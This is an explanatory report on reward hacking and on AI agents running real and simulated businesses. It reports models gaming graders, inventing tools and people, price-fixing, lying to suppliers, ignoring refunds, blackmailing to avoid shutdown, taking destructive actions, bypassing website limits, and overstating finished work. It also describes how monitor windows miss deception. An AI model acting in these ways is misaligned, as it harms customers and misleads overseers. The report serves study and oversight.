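Cassano recommends this approach to any company that uses AI heavily and has a product to optimise. Dzhulgakov agrees, and says Fireworks, which makes money when companies follow that advice, helps many customers with reinforcement learning. Intercom, which sells customer-service agents, tunes its model on Fin's conversations.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, trains the model behind its edit suggestions using rewards from a grader it built to judge each suggestion, instead of users' live reactions. This spares users from experiments and allows many attempts at the same task. But a model can also learn to exploit a grader's mistakes, and there are no users in this training to object when it does.

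Most startups would struggle to train on users' reactions the way Cursor does. Cassano says Cursor has tens of thousands of the specialised chips used for training. The company also has far more reactions to learn from, since Tab alone was handling over 400 million requests a day in 2025. Jackson and colleagues warn that even with fresh data, the signal is so noisy that training needs large batches.

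Suppose users keep 80% of the edits a startup's product makes, and the startup wants to confirm that a new version brings a relative improvement of 2.28%, to about 81.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual significance level, it would need about 7,300 interactions with each version. At 500 interactions a day in total, collecting them would take about a month. Cursor completes its whole training cycle, in which confirming an improvement is only one step, in five hours.

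### Whether cheating spreads

Cursor treats each hack as a bug to find and fix, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking is more than a collection of local bugs, because large models can reason about how people evaluate them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* calls it a structural consequence of training capable models on imperfect measures. On that view, fixing one loophole leaves the cause in place. Cursor's experience is consistent with this, since new workarounds appeared in Composer 2.5 after the company had fixed earlier ones.

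Another worry is that a model that learns to cheat on one task will misbehave elsewhere. There is fairly good evidence that cheating spreads to similar tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models that learned to cheat in a simple test environment also cheated on separate programming problems, though less often on the harder ones. But models differ. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases after it was no longer asked to look for them, while the rate for Alibaba's Qwen fell below 5%.

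Evidence that cheating leads to other kinds of misconduct is more mixed. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on its coding tasks also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users. The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The models learned to cheat in most set-ups, even when the prompt described the cheats and told them not to use them, but the effect on their other behaviour was inconsistent.

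One of the worst models misbehaved in about 13% of cases on average across six tests, mostly because it framed a colleague in 65% of cases in one test. In another set-up, a larger model misbehaved less than it had before.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether teaching a model good principles first would keep it from learning to cheat. They trained a small version of GPT-OSS to follow a written constitution with five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They then trained both this model and a copy that had not learned the constitution on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The copy's cheating rate on a set of impossible coding problems rose from 3% to 38%. The model with the constitution also learned to cheat, and rewarding it for following its rules during the same training made no difference.

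The constitution still had some effect outside coding. On text tasks unlike those in training, the model that had learned the constitution cheated about half as often as the copy that hadn't. Severe misconduct stayed near zero in both. But on one of the two coding tests, monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by models with a constitution, apparently because these models cheated on tasks where it was harder to spot. A startup that relies on monitoring, as Cursor does, could therefore overestimate its model's honesty.

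Training fixes can work when a company detects the cheating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared several on a small model. One was negative rewards for cheating, which is how Cursor dealt with broken tool calls. Another was inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that using the loophole is allowed, so that using it doesn't teach the model to break rules. The best fixes performed about as well as training without the loophole.

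For a company like Cursor, the more likely danger is that a shortcut it has missed will spread to similar coding tasks. Rarer kinds of misconduct, such as framing a colleague, would be harder to find. A model could engage in them and still do well on all the behaviour tests that Cursor lists for Composer 2, which cover ambiguous requests, instructions, unwanted edits, code quality and interruptions.

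## Andon Labs and agents that run small businesses

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup founded in 2023, studies agents that run whole businesses by putting them in charge of real vending machines, a shop and a café. These agents get slower and more misleading feedback than Cursor gets from its users, who show within an hour whether they like an edit. A customer given an excessive discount is delighted, for example, and the loss appears only in the accounts.

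Andon Labs sells evaluations to model developers. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, according to *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, an Associated Press story carried by Republic World. In September 2026 it announced Pion, an agent meant to run any company. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes Pion as a research preview with a waiting list. Alarming behaviour by the company's agents draws attention to its evaluations, and competent behaviour would help sell Pion. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the startup.

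### Seven vending machines

By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, and sales had passed $14,000. Agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, while staff filled the machines and completed purchases. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) states that no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

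One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" offering $50 of credit for $1. A customer asked for 1,000 of these credits for $1,000. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless. The customer told it to do the maths correctly, and it agreed that he was buying $50,000 of credit. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he had just bought.

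Andon Labs counts this as a direct loss of $49,000, though much of it was on paper. The same agent had agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When someone asked whether the promotion was viable, the agent calculated that the goods would cost about $493,000 and bring in $40. It then asked staff for guidance and eventually cancelled orders.

Another customer had persuaded the agent to begin each message with scores out of ten for the customer's trust and business value. Andon Labs thought the agent paid far more attention to those scores than to profit. The customer with $50,000 of credit got ten out of ten for both.

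These customers were unusually hostile. People at AI companies enjoy tricking an agent, and they tried several times a day on most machines. Andon Labs welcomes this as free testing but admits it makes the experiment less realistic.

Some false statements were harder to explain as the result of pressure. When an Andon Labs employee asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 how it used Amazon, the agent described a nonexistent script that logged into the company's account, filled the cart and stopped before placing the order. Asked for details, the agent gave a name for the tool and a list of inputs. When the employee threatened to replace the agent's model or shut the agent down, it offered to stop using the tool "unless you re-enable that workflow".

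Andon Labs found it hard to tell deception from forgetfulness in such cases. The Amazon conversation alone doesn't show whether the model had any record that the tool was missing. Another case is clearer because the model's reasoning is available. An agent running on OpenAI's small open-weight model had invented a pricing team, and an employee asked for the members' names. The model wrote in its reasoning that it did not have any names, then chose four and presented them as real people. In nearly all the deception Andon Labs found, the agent invented something to satisfy whoever was asking.

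### Models that monitor the agents

Staff could read almost every customer conversation, but not all the reasoning, tool calls and messages between agents. Andon Labs gave that work to models, in two layers:

- **Live monitoring:** oversight agents read small, overlapping windows of recent messages and report obvious problems at once.
- **Later review:** from time to time, staff export an agent's history in large chunks and ask a reasoning model to look for misbehaviour.

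The small windows save money but leave out context. Suppose each window holds 20 messages and shares five with the one before. Any exchange of up to six messages will fall entirely within one window. But if an agent tells a customer it has sent her refund, and a payment record 30 messages later shows it hasn't, no window will contain both the claim and the record. Andon Labs acknowledges that in many cases the live monitors cannot check whether an agent is telling the truth. The Amazon script would sound plausible to any monitor that lacks a list of the agent's real tools.

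The later review can connect events that are far apart, but by then the agent may have repeated the mistake many times. Both layers also depend on what the agent writes down. Andon Labs asks its agents to summarise their reasoning, lets them keep notes it says are private, and monitors both. It acknowledges that a more capable model could work out which text people read and keep its real reasons out of that text. Andon Labs has not published how often either layer misses a problem.

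A human check before purchase made up for some of these weaknesses. The agents originally identified people by their display names on Slack, the workplace chat service. Some customers copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and convinced an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody received one, because a person still had to place the order.

### Project Vend and the AI manager

Anthropic has run an office shop with Andon Labs since 2025. In the first phase, an agent called Claudius lost money and sold tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and more agents. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

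With the more mundane tools, Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item, which made it less likely to sell at a loss. It could also collect payment before ordering, compare prices in a web browser and keep records of customers and suppliers.

Anthropic also made Claudius follow procedures, and counts this among the changes that helped most. When someone requested a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before replying. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Scripts in customer service likewise helped most where an agent would otherwise have acted without the facts.

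Anthropic cannot say how much each change contributed, because it made several at once and kept adjusting them. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

The least successful addition was a second agent, Seymour Cash, which Anthropic created to act as chief executive, set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Seymour refused just over 100 requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credit doubled, and both gave up revenue entirely, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Seymour's management.

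Anthropic attributes this to Seymour and Claudius running on the same model and sharing its blind spots. Seymour also mostly judged requests that Claudius already favoured. A customer's sad story that persuaded Claudius to ask for an exception would probably persuade Seymour to grant it. The two agents were about to agree a contract with an employee for 400 pounds of onions at a fixed future price. Neither had raised the 1958 American law that bans such contracts, and another employee had to point it out.

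Conversations between the agents could also stray from the business. Claudius and Seymour sometimes wrote to each other all night about "eternal transcendence", though more forceful prompting eventually reduced these chats at Anthropic. In a deployment with the same structure, Andon Labs saw a chief executive agent describe half an hour without a reply from staff as a nuclear apocalypse.

A third agent, Clothius, did better. It designed and ordered custom clothing and other merchandise, much of which made a profit, while Claudius sold food and drink. Anthropic attributes the improvement to this clear division of work.

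A manager can also give the agent below it a reason to check less. Claudius once offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When told it had no authority to hire anyone, it replied that the CEO would have had to approve the offer anyway. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a similar pattern in teams of agents doing software and consulting work. The teams could act less safely than a single agent, largely because responsibility was diffused: agents checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

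This suggests a cheaper remedy than another layer of management. A startup could make one agent responsible for refusing bad deals and give it written rules. But if that agent ran on the same model as the others, it might still accept the onion contract.

### Vending-Bench in 2026

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine for a year. In the current version, the model starts with $500, orders stock, answers customers and negotiates with suppliers, some of them fraudulent. Andon Labs sums up the goal as "maximize money balance over time", and only the final bank balance counts. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, TechFeed reports. The main score is an average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and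 pay one another.

In this setting, agents did the opposite of giving stock away. The table shows four of Anthropic's models in order of release.

| Model | Average balance when alone | Conduct across the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017.59 | Lied about paying refunds, fixed prices |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below Opus 4.7 | Fixed prices, but less often |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | Proposed price-fixing, lied to a supplier |
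| Claude Opus 5 | $11,181.87 | Invented rival bids, ignored refunds, broke agreements |

Claude World, which reports the figure for Opus 4.6, also says that Andon Labs was not especially worried by a model's behaviour in a simulation. Andon Labs was more concerned that developers were moving from training helpful assistants to using reinforcement learning to make models achieve goals.

Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less, but honesty was probably not the main reason for its lower earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, accepted supplier prices about twice as high and often left its machine mostly empty. It also did better with less reasoning. At its maximum setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, and the harness shortened its history more than twice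 as often. Andon Labs suspects it was forgetting things, as OpenClaw forgot Summer Yue's instruction.

Andon Labs was also uneasy about why Opus 4.8 behaved better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had written that integrity mattered more than short-term gains, but when Opus 4.8 turned down a dubious scheme, its reasoning was mostly about the risk of being caught. In one run it considered whether a rival could report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed it, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

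*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices in five competitive runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, but GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations that Andon Labs has not released, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in four of 12. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would produce a gap at least that large about 10% of the time.

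Part of the difference is that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude. But the share of its emails that concerned coordination was also more than twice Opus 4.8's.

Fable 5 often identified the problem in its reasoning before going ahead. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later in the same run considered presenting an agreement as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that what the model refuses to do depends more on how easily an act could be detected than on how much harm it would do. That would worry anyone who relies on monitoring, but the model may instead have refused because insurance fraud is a more familiar example of a crime. Testing the idea would require pairs of acts that are equally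 harmful but differ in how easy they are to detect.

Opus 5 then set the record for a model running alone, with $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes that figure to the competitive version, but TechFeed gives separate results for the competition. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

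In the competitive runs, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. These were truces over prices, so breaking them was dishonest towards the other agents but could benefit customers. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge no less than $2.15 for a drink, then charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) summarises.

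Refunds are a better measure of harm to customers. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six competitive runs, reasoning that ignoring complaints saved money and carried no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If that sum also covers six runs, it comes to about $109 a run, or 1.5% of the winning balance, so Opus 5 gained very little by ignoring complaints.

The simulation did little to discourage any of this. Agents could complain to management, but every complaint got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened.

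TechFeed notes that, days earlier, Anthropic had introduced Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models. Both findings could be correct, since a model can be honest in most conversations and still invent a rival bid when it is judged only on how much money it makes. A startup whose agent negotiates with suppliers would need to test for this kind of deception itself.

### The shop in San Francisco

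Andon Market, a shop run by an agent called Luna, opened in April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave Luna $100,000 and a bank card, and told it to make a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It chose the stock, hired the staff, and manages the shop through security cameras, email, Slack and a telephone.

The shop has lost a lot of money, though reports differ on how much. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, drawing on The New York Times, puts the loss at $62,000 after four months. In September, SFGate reported that the original $100,000 was down to $60,000, which would be a loss of $40,000. The reports may count costs such as rent differently. According to Slashdot, SFGate also found that the shop earned far less than it spent on running the model.

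SFGate's reporter had to pick up a telephone to order a soda from Luna, the store's AI agent, although a clerk who could have sold it to him was standing at the counter. Luna misheard the brand as "lollipop". The clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he was almost running the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to go to the back because that would leave the shop floor unattended.

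Luna was a lenient manager. It approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. Employees arrived late 27 times, and Entrepreneur reports that Luna answered each time with some form of "no worries". But it also posted one employee's salary in a public channel and often messaged staff at night.

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Luna's own handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days. The employee was on time for only six shifts, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift, and by then Luna had lost track of the handbook.

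Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, describes how the dismissal came about:

1. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months, but took no action under the employee's contract.
2. Andon Labs stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules.
3. It then asked Luna to assess whether the employee was still a good fit.
4. Luna recommended parting ways.
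5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Calling this Luna's decision is generous, because Andon Labs conceded that it had to remind Luna to act, and the company's second question nearly suggested the answer. Andon Labs has also said that people intervene only when the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision, according to Ynet News' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Luna's failure to enforce its attendance policy was neither illegal nor unethical, but the company still stepped in. Barmann reports that Luna then recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview and may have been underqualified.

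Staff have some protection from Luna's mistakes. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. According to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, humans also handle personnel matters, such as paying employees when Luna cancels a shift. These arrangements are sensible, but they mean the shop doesn't test how an agent would manage people without a company behind it.

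### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, managed by an agent called Mona that at first ran on Google's Gemini. Mona's instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them.

In its first week of ordering, the AI agent Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but staff expected them to explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes these stories from Andon Labs but objects that the experiment burdens people outside it, including the recipients of Mona's "EMERGENCY" emails.

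By August the café had spent about $38,000 and taken in $9,000, according to the Israeli news site ynet, which also reports that Mona cut its orders after Andon Labs switched it to GPT-5.5. In November, a customer who went to buy a cinnamon bun found the display case empty. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026) reports that Mona had stopped ordering fresh food altogether because unsold pastries were going to waste. The only food left was a packaged chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. A barista said that people came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left.

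The café now makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, running Mona costs at least as much as the café takes in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

### Too generous or too greedy

Anthropic suspects that its shop's problems arose largely because its models were trained to be helpful and so made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Andon Labs links the later misconduct to models being trained to achieve goals. According to Barmann, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Inc. that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless".

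Luna runs on a 2026 model and was told to make a profit, yet it excused lateness that kept the shop closed, so a recent model and a profit goal are not enough to make an agent ruthless. Luna may be more lenient than agents in Vending-Bench because it deals with employees who ask for favours in a chat, as Claudius's customers did, while those agents deal mostly with simulated suppliers and rivals. Forgetting its own rules may also explain much of Luna's leniency.

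The choice of model affects how an agent behaves. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 played the same game with the same goal, and only Fable 5 proposed cartels. Mona went from ordering too much to ordering too little after a change of model, although the record of earlier waste may have contributed.

There is less evidence about the effect of the prompt. A person told to maximise profit would normally assume that fraud was excluded, but the instruction "maximize money balance" does not explicitly rule it out. TechRepublic cites a separate benchmark in which a clear instruction not to coerce workers reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. But Andon Labs' vending agents gave discounts in 2025 despite explicit orders not to. The obvious experiment is to rerun Vending-Bench with one added sentence that forbids lying and price-fixing, and compare the number of cartels.

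Knowing that the setting is artificial also affects some of the models' decisions. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 was sometimes more careful because it considered what penalties the simulation's designers might have programmed. Vending-Bench could therefore make a model look better or worse than it would be in a real shop, but testing this with real customers would risk letting an agent defraud them.

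## What startups inherit from model developers

A startup that rents a model inherits the tendencies that the developer's training produced, which may include being too generous or not honest enough. It also benefits from the developer's alignment work.

That work reaches a product in two ways. Training changes the model's weights, so its effects apply wherever the model runs. The developer also runs classifiers and monitoring on its own servers to catch misuse. Anthropic distinguished the two when it reported that Claude models had gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Those models had their usual safety training, but they ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds for general release.

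### Whose instructions prevail

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document that describes how their models should behave, and train their models towards it. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. It has revised the text several times, most recently on 29 October 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by where they come from:

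1. Root rules, which nobody can override. Most are prohibitions, for example on helping to make weapons.
2. System rules, which only OpenAI can set and which may differ between products.
3. Instructions from the "developer", which here means the company building on the model.
4. Requests from the user.
5. Guidelines, such as defaults about style, which the context alone can override.

Tool results, attachments and quoted text have no authority unless an instruction higher up grants it.

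Under this ranking, a customer who tells the refund agent to ignore the refund policy has less authority than the shop. Instructions hidden in an uploaded receipt or sent in an email from the kettle's manufacturer have no authority. The Spec also tells the model to respect the spirit of its instructions as well as their letter, which should stop it from exchanging a final-sale lamp just to refund the replacement.

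The Spec doesn't give the shop a separate level of authority, so the shop's policy and the startup's rules both count as developer instructions. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the one in the later message takes priority. A startup that wants its own limits to hold should therefore put them after the shop's policy or, better, enforce them in the payment tool.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, ranks the parties in much the same way. It compares the company building on the model to a fairly trusted employer. Claude should follow that company's instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business purpose, even an unstated one. The company may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them. Regardless of the company's instructions, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere. It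 should also never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

Under either document, the shop could forbid its agent to give refunds. In one of OpenAI's examples, a customer service agent has no authority over refunds, must sound sympathetic when it refuses, and must keep its instructions private. If a customer asks, the agent should explain that staff have to approve refunds but not mention that it was told to sound sympathetic.

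The documents differ more on lying. OpenAI treats honesty as a default that a company can override with an explicit instruction. In another example, a company wants to hide that its bot is built on GPT-4, so the bot replies that it isn't sure which model it uses. OpenAI warns that misleading people may break its usage policies, so in such cases it relies on acting against the company's account rather than having the model refuse. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude decline to name the underlying model, but doesn't let it deny being Claude.

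Suppose the shop tells its agent to say that final-sale goods never qualify for a refund, even when they arrive broken. In Australia, this could mislead customers about their legal rights. The constitution tells Claude not to help a business break consumer-protection law at users' expense. The Model Spec should lead to the same result, because its system-level rule about obeying the law outranks the shop's instructions. But either model would need information about where the customer lives and what the law there requires, so a startup would be unwise to use the model's refusals as a legal check on its customers' policies.

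The models also do not fully follow these documents. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons. Training can lag behind changes to the text, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new setting.

### Training that carries over to agents

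Anthropic found such a gap in 2025, when it placed models in fictional dilemmas and some of them blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in the same test.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer account of this work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on patterns in the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about rogue AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This could matter to startups, which often give their agents new names, but the result covers one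 older model in one scenario.

The researchers then trained Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which gave it an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training examples | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The model resists temptations very similar to those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
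| The same, with the model explaining its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | 1% |
| The model advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples worked as well as the largest set while using a small fraction of the text, even though the model in them only talks to a user and doesn't act. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Misconduct was 19% without the rewriting, so the quality of the answers mattered a great deal.

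In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations also helped, even though the model never needed the tools. A startup's prompt nearly always contains such descriptions, so this result is encouraging for products that look nothing like the tests.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and few refund agents will be in a situation where blackmail is possible. Tests of destructive actions are more relevant to startups. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a test in Claude Code where testers supplied the beginning of the model's output. Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6, the model that deleted PocketOS's database. These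 rates don't measure how often the models act destructively in ordinary work, because the test starts the model partway through a response that someone else chose. They suggest that newer training roughly halved the rate of destructive actions but didn't eliminate them.

### Persistence and exaggerated success

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes Claude models taking actions nobody had asked for on real websites. In most cases, the models worked around a restriction when they could not finish a task as given, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

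When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there and finish the calculation. Mythos 5 found access tokens in a file that a local government's property map sends to browsers, then used them to query the map's server directly. PocketOS's agent had similarly searched for a token when it had a login problem.

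In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to perform example tasks on random web pages. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the model submitted a tip claiming to recall "someone matching the description". The page had not described a suspect. The model's instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and did not mean to deceive anyone. Most people would infer that they shouldn't send the police a false tip, but the model did not.

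A written rule did not always help either. In another evaluation, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The model sent the police a tip on 18 July, and they marked it as spam. But Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, even though it had the full transcripts and had been reviewing them since July. A startup with fewer staff could easily take longer.

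Anthropic can retrain its own models, but its remedies were mostly controls outside the model, of kinds also available to startups. It stopped some evaluations, moved others offline and heavily restricted its web tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

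Other failures leave no trace on anyone's website. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that models often exaggerate their success on work that is hard to check. It draws mainly on the author's use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When asked to reproduce a published experiment, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without saying so. On large tasks, its reports tended to list everything it had done, sometimes with tick marks, and play down what was missing. When the author asked directly whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not.

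A second model reviewing the work could catch some of this, but a persuasive report sometimes misled it, even when its instructions named the exact kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated could also look better to a reviewer than honest runs that had achieved more.

The post's tentative explanation is that developers reward models for work that looks good to an imperfect grader, which would make this behaviour a form of reward hacking. The evidence is mostly one researcher's experience with unusually hard tasks, and the post predicts much less of it when people closely supervise ordinary coding. The post put the chance of a great improvement within a year at about 70%, but predicted that similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the right answer.

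A shop can easily confirm that its agent refunded $60 to the right card. It would have more trouble checking the agent's work if it asked the agent to examine 300 photographs of damaged kettles and find the cause of the damage. The agent might open 80, propose a plausible packaging fault and describe its review as complete. The startup could catch this shortcut by having the harness count the photographs the agent opened, but it still wouldn't know whether the diagnosis was right.

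### When a new model breaks the product

Developers often correct such faults in the next model, but switching to it can cause new ones. One of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed runs older models alongside newer ones because upgrades can break its agent's workflows. Pan and colleagues explain that the prompts, harness and tests all become fitted to one model's behaviour.

Suppose the refund agent's first model often failed to confirm the amount, so the startup repeated that rule three times in the prompt. A new model that follows instructions more closely might ask the customer to confirm three times. The payment tool might also reject the new model's "$60" if the old model always wrote "60.00". If the startup built its tests from the old model's replies, they could fail good answers that use different wording. If it also upgrades the model that judges the replies, scores may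 change because the new judge is stricter.

A better overall score can hide these problems. Suppose the old model passes 180 of 200 test conversations and the new one passes 186. The new model may have fixed 16 failures and introduced 10 new ones. If all 10 involve damaged goods, the shop will receive complaints about something that used to work. The startup needs to examine each test that changed from a pass to a failure, as well as the total.

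A newer model can also be worse at a particular job, as Claude Opus 4.8 was at running a simulated vending machine. Companies seldom publish details of bad migrations, though the Stockholm café's change of model may have been one.

Changes in what a model refuses or corrects could be just as disruptive. A stricter model might decline to tell a homeware shop's customer which kitchen knife cuts through bone. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that the August 2026 revision of the Model Spec clarified how models should handle false premises. If a customer writes "since you give refunds for 60 days" and the shop doesn't, a model trained on the new text may answer her differently. The startup had no part in that decision and may learn of it only from its tests.

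Model developers offer some help. In July 2026 OpenAI added separate guides to using, migrating to and prompting eight models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6, according to Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026). Having separate guides suggests that the same prompt doesn't work equally well on all eight models.

Keeping the old model is only a temporary solution, because its host eventually withdraws it. Microsoft scheduled its standard deployments of GPT-4o for retirement on 31 March 2026, with automatic upgrades from 9 March, according to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*. A startup that missed the notice could have found its agent running on a different model.

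### What a rented model keeps out of reach

A startup that rents a model sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, so it cannot use several methods that alignment researchers rely on.

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model, for example to find signs that it recognises a test or represents a statement as false. Such evidence might have helped Andon Labs decide whether its agent was lying about the Amazon script or had lost track of its tools. But they need the model's weights to record those calculations, and developers of closed models keep the weights private because anyone who had them could run a copy of the model.

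A model's written reasoning is easier to study but is often hidden too. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI explains that companies using some of its models receive at most a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI withholds the full text because it may contain material that breaks OpenAI's rules, and to protect it from competitors. A startup can monitor the summary and the agent's tool calls, but it cannot tell what the summary left out. OpenAI may also add system messages that the startup never sees, which makes it harder to trace a strange reply to its cause.

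Startups are also limited in how they can retrain models. A small company could afford to generate the three million tokens of advice examples that worked so well for Anthropic, but applying them is harder. Anthropic trained its models on documents about the constitution before turning them into assistants, and developers of closed models do not normally give customers access at that stage. Some hosts sell limited fine-tuning, but Microsoft's retirement schedule covers fine-tuned models too, so a startup has to repeat the work on the replacement. Pan and colleagues found that teams also preferred prompting because it needs fewer examples.

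### What open weights change

A startup that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware avoids most of these restrictions. It can read all the model's reasoning, record its internal calculations and retrain it, and nobody can force the startup to upgrade. Of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, the few that used open models did so to reduce the cost of very large workloads or to comply with rules against sharing sensitive data. One team used processors its company already owned to fine-tune a model for maintaining infrastructure.

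The other teams mostly tested the strongest models they could get and chose the one that worked best. They considered the models' price small compared with the cost of the doctors or engineers whose time the agent saved. Open models have improved greatly since those interviews in 2025, and Cursor built a commercial coding agent on one. But a startup that picks an open model still often gives up some capability and needs staff who can run and retrain the model.

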